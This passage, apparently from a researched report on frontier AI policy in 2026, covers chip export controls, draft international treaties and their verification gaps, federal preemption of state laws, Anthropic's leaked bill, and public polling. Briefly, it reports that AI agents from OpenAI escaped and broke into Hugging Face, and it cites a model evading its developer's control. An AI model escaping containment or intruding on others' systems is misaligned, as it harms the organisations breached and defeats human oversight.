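Those comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so the real American lead may be longer. A rival that learns partly by copying the leader would also slow down once it had nothing new to copy. Even so, a three-month lead could disappear quickly. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 60-day waiting period would set the leader back about 108 days over two generations of models.

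The objection about rivals is therefore a serious one against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against most of the development rules now in force, because writing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes little time. Better protection for model weights can even help the leader keep its lead, because it makes the weights harder for rivals to steal.

The United States is trying to lengthen that lead with chip controls. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is second-tier. But Chinese companies had been able to use better chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. On November 19, the US Commerce Department published a rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's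 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to prevent diversion to China.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely.

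In the stag hunt, a country with a more secure lead loses less by pacing alone. If pacing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, a country would need only a 50% chance that its rival would pace, down from 67%. But chip controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. Chips made entirely in China would be harder for foreign inspectors to count, and the main plans for verifying a slowdown depend on counting chips.

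### Two plans for a treaty

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield would use this concentration to support four institutions. Countries would first regulate their own frontier developers. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then check those national rules, try out inspections of data centres and help share AI's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop any country without certified rules from importing the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that it was still where it should be. Finally, the United States and its allies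 could train frontier models in a secure joint project.

Access to chips would give countries a reason to take part in the joint project, but a weaker one for a country that can make good chips itself, as China hopes to do. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. Until then, China might see the project as a stronger rival and speed up its own work.

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, which would lead an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between those two alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. The treaty would allow people to keep using existing AI but would restrict new development:

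- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so even its training would now be illegal.
- **Chips.** Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Owners could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
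- **Research.** Member countries would prohibit work that could lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, but could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

A rough calculation shows how the limits on chips and training fit together. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would reach 10^22 operations in two weeks, so its owner could easily carry out a medium-sized run without approval. Reaching 10^24 would take about four years.

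The draft treaty includes inspections to assure countries that others are complying, and sanctions in case a country wants to race anyway. It therefore doesn't depend on the race being a stag hunt, in which each country would rather hold back if the others do. But the sanctions would be hard to use against the United States or China, which would run the council. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for the full treaty, so they propose starting with measures that build trust and transparency.

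### What nobody can yet verify

Inspectors would find some limits much easier to check than others.

| Limit | How outsiders could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No large training runs | Count chips, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres | Hidden chips, or training spread across many small sites |
| No forbidden work on known chips | Give inspectors physical access to them | Training disguised as ordinary use of a model |
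| No research towards superintelligence | Interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, gather intelligence | New ideas tested on a few computers |
| No early use of a new model for AI research | Place embedded evaluators inside companies | Anything the company conceals |

Many chips already in use are a problem because nobody has a complete record of where they are. Scher and colleagues say remote attestation, in which a chip reports on its own activity, is at an early stage and wouldn't replace inspections. An owner could refuse to update the chip's software, and inspectors can't visit a chip without knowing its location.

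The line between training a model and using it is also becoming less clear. During reinforcement learning, a model does much the same work as it would for a customer. An inspector might need to see what happens to the results to tell training from use, but a company or government might refuse to allow this for reasons of commercial secrecy or national security.

Better methods could defeat the treaty even if inspectors found every chip. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years. A run too small to require approval could then produce a model that the treaty was written to prevent. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design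 behind most language models, did by a factor of about seven.

That is why the draft treaty restricts research, which is the hardest activity to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the treaty, takes no position on exactly which research to prohibit. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, because investigators could interview many of them. This becomes less reassuring as AI agents do more of the research, because a government could hide a project that employed very few people.

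*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several imperfect checks could work well together, but warns that better algorithms or training across scattered sites could make verification much harder. A government can prepare for an agreement without slowing its own companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a US national laboratory develop verification technology, with help from Nvidia, so that the country could later stop racing and make an agreement. This seems worth doing whether governments are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because better verification would help them trust a rival in the first case and detect cheating in the second.

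### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the dialogue covers far more than the systems that campaigners want to ban.

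Bessent said he expected that, before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, the countries would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. If they did, each side would learn how the other checks models for danger, but not whether the other was obeying a limit.

After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. It limits how AI is used, so neither country has to slow its research to comply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not go into how to define superintelligence. A treaty to prevent superintelligence would need such a definition.

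The incident channel is the closest the two countries have come to the trust-building measures MIRI would begin with. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report or what they should do after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

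Even a basic channel could help if another group of AI agents escaped. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for reporting incidents, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

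## Whether rules on development put power in too few hands

A government that registers every advanced chip and approves every large training run has a great deal of power, and so do the few companies it approves. Howard argued in 2023 that such controls could do more damage than they prevent, because they would end the wide sharing of knowledge and technology that open societies depend on.

Howard argues that a company with the full model can retrain it, study its parameters and run it without restrictions, while its customers get only a chat window. Under a licensing law, only approved companies could build frontier models, and their advantage would grow because they could use each model to improve the data and methods behind the next. He expects people who want power to steal or buy the weights, or to seek senior jobs at the licensed companies and in the agency that licenses them.

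Howard worries about that agency as much as about the companies. An unelected board with the final say over who may build frontier AI would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He also thinks officials would have to monitor many people's personal computers as well as data centres, because volunteers can train a model together over the internet on the chips they use for gaming.

The surveillance problem is more serious when the threshold is lower. If a gaming chip performs 5 × 10^13 useful operations per second, and slow home connections don't slow the work, it would take a million chips about three weeks to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A project with a million volunteers would be hard to hide, so officials could find it without inspecting anyone's home. But 10,000 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty in the same time.

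The rest of Howard's argument applies mainly to proposals like the Sanders–Casar bill, with its charters for AI companies. SB 53, RAISE and the AI Act require no licence and don't forbid publishing a model's weights.

### Power without a licensing board

Supporters of development rules reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Even without licensing, only a handful of American companies can afford to train a frontier model. Howard himself lists causes unrelated to regulation, such as Google's data, in-house chips and huge number of users. Companies also keep some of their strongest models for themselves.

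Some development rules could even weaken the feedback loop that Howard fears. A company that had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research would gain less from building it first. Howard would rather give everyone access to powerful models. The best open-weight models already provide some of that access, which is a good reason to be wary of rules that would outlaw them. But the company that trains an open model still chooses whether to publish the next one.

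Legislators can also exempt small companies. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic praised the law for sparing startups that are unlikely to build powerful models. If complying with a safety law cost $10 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a startup with $20 million, but 2% for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold and 0.1% for one with $10 billion. A threshold based only on computation would not protect the startup in this way. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

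Howard's fear of the state is better supported. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic that shut down two of its most advanced models. Officials and executives settled the matter in what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). No licensing board existed, so the government used powers it already had. The state intervened even though development was unregulated, and the lack of regulation left Anthropic with no settled procedure for defending itself. A law that made officials give reasons and answer to a court could have limited their power.

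### Karpf's objection to rules that a company designs

Howard wants the law to leave development alone, whereas Karpf wants the government to be tougher. Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, believes Amodei's concern about AI is sincere but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. In his view, Amodei consistently asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

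Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail without the legal force and threat of large fines that bank supervisors have. He also sees a problem with pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he thinks they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn as much, he thinks the money will come from people with a stake in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

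Amodei's November proposal answers part of this by making embedded evaluators compulsory, but it doesn't settle who would pay them. One solution is the American banking model, in which national banks pay fees to a federal regulator that employs the examiners, so no bank can choose a more lenient examiner. Examiners can still leave for better-paid jobs in banking, so governments often make officials wait before joining a company they supervised.

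A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be good policy. Karpf's objection is strongest when the company also controls the details, because small changes in wording can determine whether a rule places any burden on the company.

### Money and influence in AI lawmaking

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Many people expect capture in AI to produce strict rules that keep out newcomers. Howard noted that many of the frontier regulation white paper's authors had links to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by their investors. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Trump administration made the same argument against the states. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked draft that attributed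 laws like California's to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

SB 53 gives this theory some support. Anthropic says the law formalises practices that responsible companies already followed voluntarily. A leading company therefore gives up little by supporting it, while a new competitor has to build the same systems from scratch. But the law also stops the leaders from quietly dropping those practices when competition gets harder, and its revenue threshold spares most newcomers.

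Most of the visible pressure has been for weaker rules. California's legislators weakened SB 53's fines and reporting duties before they passed it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress.

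Companies also work against each other. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and advocacy groups supported a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested an approach closer to a bill in Illinois. Money does not always bring influence, either. PBS's republished version of Kim and O'Brien's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) links to a story whose headline says it "didn't go well" when the AI and cryptocurrency industries tested their influence in Illinois.

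Companies gain less visible influence when legislators need their expertise. Amodei said in December 2026 that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic for wording that reflected its approach, and that his staff responded with a complete draft law. Howard had warned in 2023 that officials who don't understand AI have little choice but to defer to the industry. He wanted governments to hire more people who understand it, which supporters of development rules also favour.

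### The attempt to stop states regulating AI

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so American companies mainly face state laws. Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, would change that. The dispute over preemption is about both whether to regulate AI development and who should decide.

The Trump administration and its allies have tried several ways to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against it. Later that year, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but some Republican governors objected and this failed too.

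On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state's law, the order also directed White House advisers to write recommendations for Congress, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

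They published those recommendations on March 20, 2026. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would lose the power to:

- regulate AI development, which the White House considers a matter of interstate commerce and national security;
- penalise developers when someone else breaks the law using their models;
- place undue burdens on lawful uses of AI.

States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or punish fraud. They would still decide where companies may build data centres and could set rules for their own use of AI.

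The framework goes further than the usual argument for regulating uses. If a criminal used a model to hack into a hospital, a state could prosecute the criminal but could not penalise the developer for the criminal's conduct, however weak the model's safeguards were. The framework would also limit state rules on uses. The law firm Steptoe contrasts it with Blackburn's bill, the Trump America AI Act, which would override state laws more narrowly and impose a legal duty of care on chatbot developers.

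### One national rule or fifty

In a post quoted by Kim and O'Brien, Sacks said that "50 different state regulatory regimes" threaten to stifle innovation and America's lead in AI. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. Texans who dislike California's rules can't vote out the lawmakers who wrote them. Congress represents both states, so there is a democratic argument for a national law as well as a commercial one. A national law could also apply everywhere and draw on federal intelligence agencies, which states don't have.

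The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI law. SB 53 and RAISE are so alike that a company that complies with one has done most of what the other requires. State rules on uses vary more, and Kim and O'Brien list Colorado, California, Utah and Texas as states that have passed laws covering AI across the private sector. Yet the framework would forbid all state regulation of development but only "undue" burdens on uses.

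Opponents mainly object that the framework would remove the states' rules on developers without replacing them. The framework recommends that national security agencies have the skills to evaluate advanced AI, but it would not require companies to prevent catastrophic risks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups now suing the frontier companies, said the country was not taking the problem "seriously enough". State officials also dislike losing their authority. When the House returned to preemption in June, Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state leaders as afraid that they could no longer limit the technology's worst effects.

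Some opponents of federal preemption would accept it in return for a strong national law. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

### What Congress has offered

Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, made the first serious offer on June 4, 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. General laws and laws on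 companion chatbots would have stayed in force, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

The bipartisan AI draft would preempt state laws for three years, which is a long time in AI. In June 2023 the best public model was GPT-4. The time limit would at least force Congress to reconsider, but states would have to wait for it to expire before responding to new dangers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the plan the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its sweeping preemption.

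Obernolte and Trahan introduced a later version in July as the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Less than three weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that talks were at a standstill. Some safety groups, and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

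### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have required frontier companies to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have checked the companies and their models.

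Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although he praised its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. He noted that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the company they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", much like Karpf's warning about Arthur Andersen.

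Blocking a model would also have been difficult. Commerce would have had to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The risk would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The judge would have given Commerce's opinion no special weight and would have had to consider how a blocking order might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

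A simple rule shows why both harms matter. If *p* is the chance that a model causes a disaster, blocking it is worthwhile when:

*p* > cost of a wrongful block ÷ (cost of a wrongful block + damage from the disaster)

Suppose wrongly blocking a model would cost $200 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion. Blocking is then worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds about 2%. A judge who wanted proof that disaster was likely would allow the release of a model with a 10% chance of causing one. The draft did not require such proof, but a cautious judge could easily cite the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" to refuse to block a model.

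| Proposal | Duties on frontier developers | Power to stop a model | State rules it would override |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | None on catastrophic risk | None | All rules on development, and undue burdens on uses |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment by outside evaluators who must meet federal requirements | The government could stop deployment | Laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and RAISE |
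| Senate draft | A duty of care | The government could block unsafe models | State AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety frameworks, reports and outside evaluation | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Laws on frontier AI, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic had its own reason to want a high bar for halting a model, because it had lost the use of two models to export controls that summer. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power. He also said the government would keep its export controls and other national-security powers. The leaked text seems to conflict with that second statement, since it barred any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model.

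Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply and argues that officials should be able to block a dangerous model before defending the decision in court. Blocking first makes sense if the model could do permanent damage. It also gives officials a powerful threat, because a company can lose customers during even a short block. A strict deadline for the court hearing would limit that threat without delaying the block.

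Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption wording, which Cimino called "not precise enough". In December, Amodei said he hadn't read the text, that its preemption was too broad, and that he would personally lobby on AI policy at the state and federal levels. Karpf can cite the episode as good evidence that a company's detailed drafting can be weaker than its leader's public position. It also suggests that publicity helps, because Anthropic started to back down within days of the leak.

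### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it first. Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. Democrats had already rejected some preemption proposals because they feared the proposals would weaken the laws of California, Illinois and New York, so Congress is now less likely to override state laws on the White House's terms.

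Even after the elections, Democrats cannot pass a strict law alone, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Trump can veto any that pass. Republicans who want one national rule will probably demand some preemption of state laws in return for their votes, so the new majority will have to decide how strong a federal law must be to justify that. Hashim would want any such law to let regulators strengthen its standards over time. Anthropic's draft did not allow this, so once it had overridden the state laws, only another act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

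## What people have said when asked: polls, elections and citizens' assemblies

Members of the new Congress will easily find evidence that Americans want tighter control of AI, but they will find it harder to work out from that evidence which law the public wants. Public opinion has so far changed few decisions about frontier AI.

### Speed, superintelligence and trust

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI in the United States was developing too fast. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. These figures come from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 people from a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits at random. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also thought it was too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from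 the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Slowing AI development appeals to people when nobody mentions a drawback. In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, sponsored the poll and had no obvious reason to want that answer.

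Most of the polling on superintelligence comes from groups that want to prohibit it. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% opposed superhuman AI. That figure combines people who never want it with people who would accept it once it was proved safe and controllable. The second group agrees with the institute's statement but might well reject the Sanders–Casar bill, whose ban is permanent. ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025, in which 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-October survey in which over half of American voters also opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

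These majorities are compatible with the CBS result. A person can want better medical software and still oppose a system that surpasses everyone, which is roughly how Casar describes his own view. But the polls don't show where people would draw the line between the two. The dispute over the bill's definitions showed that this line determines whether a ban would cover models already in use.

| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | Choice offered | Main result |
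|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, for itself | September 2026, 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Several policies on superhuman AI, from fast development to never | 64% never, or not until proven safe |
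| YouGov, for ControlAI | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | Support or oppose outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% support |

People who want the government to regulate AI don't necessarily trust it to do the job well. The Pew Research Center, which takes no positions on policy, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

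The parties did no better in the AP-NORC survey, where 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling the issue. None of these surveys offered a citizens' assembly as an alternative, so they can't show that people would trust one more than companies or politicians.

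### How much the wording matters

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, the margin in either direction is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of people giving an answer and *n* is the number surveyed. For an even split among 2,140 people, this comes to 2.1 percentage points. AP-NORC reports 2.9, because a real panel isn't a simple random sample and the pollsters have to adjust it to match the population.

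A change of wording can shift the result far more than that. Just before the November elections, the polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves, in a poll paid for by OpenAI. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) notes that only 33% of the second half reported any influence.

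The gap was 24 points, and chance alone would rarely produce one of more than about 4 between halves of that size. Any wish OpenAI had for voters to seem indifferent to data centres can't explain the gap, since the same sponsor paid for both halves. Lundry's explanation is that people asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little, but many say it didn't matter when they have an easy way to do so.

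A poll sponsored by a group with a stake in the answer can produce results similar to other polls. Route Fifty's *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) cites a survey of 1,588 people by the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions. Nearly 80% thought it extremely or very important to develop AI in a way that protects workers. AP-NORC, which doesn't represent workers, found that about 8 in 10 adults also considered protecting workers extremely or very important.

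The bigger problem with both questions is that people could call everything important. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 also wanted the government to keep AI under human control, about half rated innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competition with China. Someone who rated both safety and innovation highly did not say which should give way if they conflict. In the AFL-CIO survey, 92% supported holding governments accountable for using AI safely and responsibly, which few people would oppose.

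Questions closer to a real law are more useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had YouGov survey 1,601 adult Californians in June and July 2025, shortly before SB 53 passed. Respondents wanted the government to make companies run safety tests on their most capable systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. That is support for regulating development, and it goes further than SB 53, which makes large developers publish a plan but doesn't prescribe any tests. The survey probably had little influence on the law, because SB 53 follows the advice of experts who had reported before the survey began.

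### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 American states voted on 47 local measures about data centres. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Other counts include fewer measures but show the same pattern. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four council decisions to rezone land for data centres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

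These votes had more direct force than almost any other public decision about AI. Ten were advisory, but the vote in Wilmington overturned the rezonings immediately. The voters were deciding about land, though, and opposition grew as data centres got closer to home. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters were evenly split on data centres nationally, at 40% each way, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

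When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. If enough places refused data centres, the shortage of computing power might slow frontier development, but it would also slow a hospital's software and would not make any model safer.

Whether the issue also affected the races for Congress and governor depends heavily on how pollsters asked about it.

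| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | The positions had any influence | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
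| TrueDot, choice from 15 issues | Data centres were the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove the vote | 1% |

The last figure comes from the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, who said that AI was "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The figures at the top and bottom of the table can all be right, because someone can count AI among several major factors and still vote mainly on prices. In NBC's exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and almost as many said the same about the cost of living.

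NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. In AP-NORC's national survey in September, they led by only 2 points on handling AI in general. The polls covered different questions and different people, so the results don't contradict each other. But Democrats may overestimate their support if they read the exit poll as backing for their whole AI policy.

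Election results don't settle the matter either. Democrats who took hard lines against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers". But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set candidates apart. Another possible explanation is that Democrats ran these advertisements mostly where it was harder for them to win.

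Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted how many defeated members of Congress had supported the AI industry. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published, 13 had "booster" scores on its scale. This count can't show whether AI affected the results unless it is compared with the scores of Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans in close races were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would likely be boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

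AI data centres gave candidates a popular target and probably helped some of them, mostly because voters connected data centres with rising bills. There is no good evidence that opinions about frontier safety or superintelligence decided a race. Politicians may respond anyway, since they can see that opposing data centres is popular and supporting them rarely wins votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

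### Why some safety advocates went to the public

For years, most people who worried about advanced AI tried to persuade researchers, company leaders and officials. MIRI spent much of that time on technical research. In January 2024, it said in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, so it would put more effort into winning an international halt and explaining the danger to a broad audience. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers the following year.

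Advocates had reason to change their strategy. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause, and no leading laboratory did. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted only until his successor took office, and a single governor's veto stopped SB 1047. Officials who privately agree with an advocate may also do nothing if they expect that acting would hurt them politically. A campaign can reduce that risk by showing them that voters care, which is especially useful when AI companies and their investors are spending heavily on elections.

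The shift is partly a change in emphasis. ControlAI still spends much of its time briefing legislators, but an MP is more likely to attend a briefing after constituents have written to them. PauseAI chose protest from the start.

Public campaigns also have drawbacks. According to Newsweek, Republican and Democratic members of Congress held similar average views on AI safety before the elections but differed sharply on data centres. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Safety advocates who join the popular campaign against data centres could therefore turn AI safety, which has support in both parties, into a partisan issue. They would then find it harder to get the Republican votes that a federal safety law needs.

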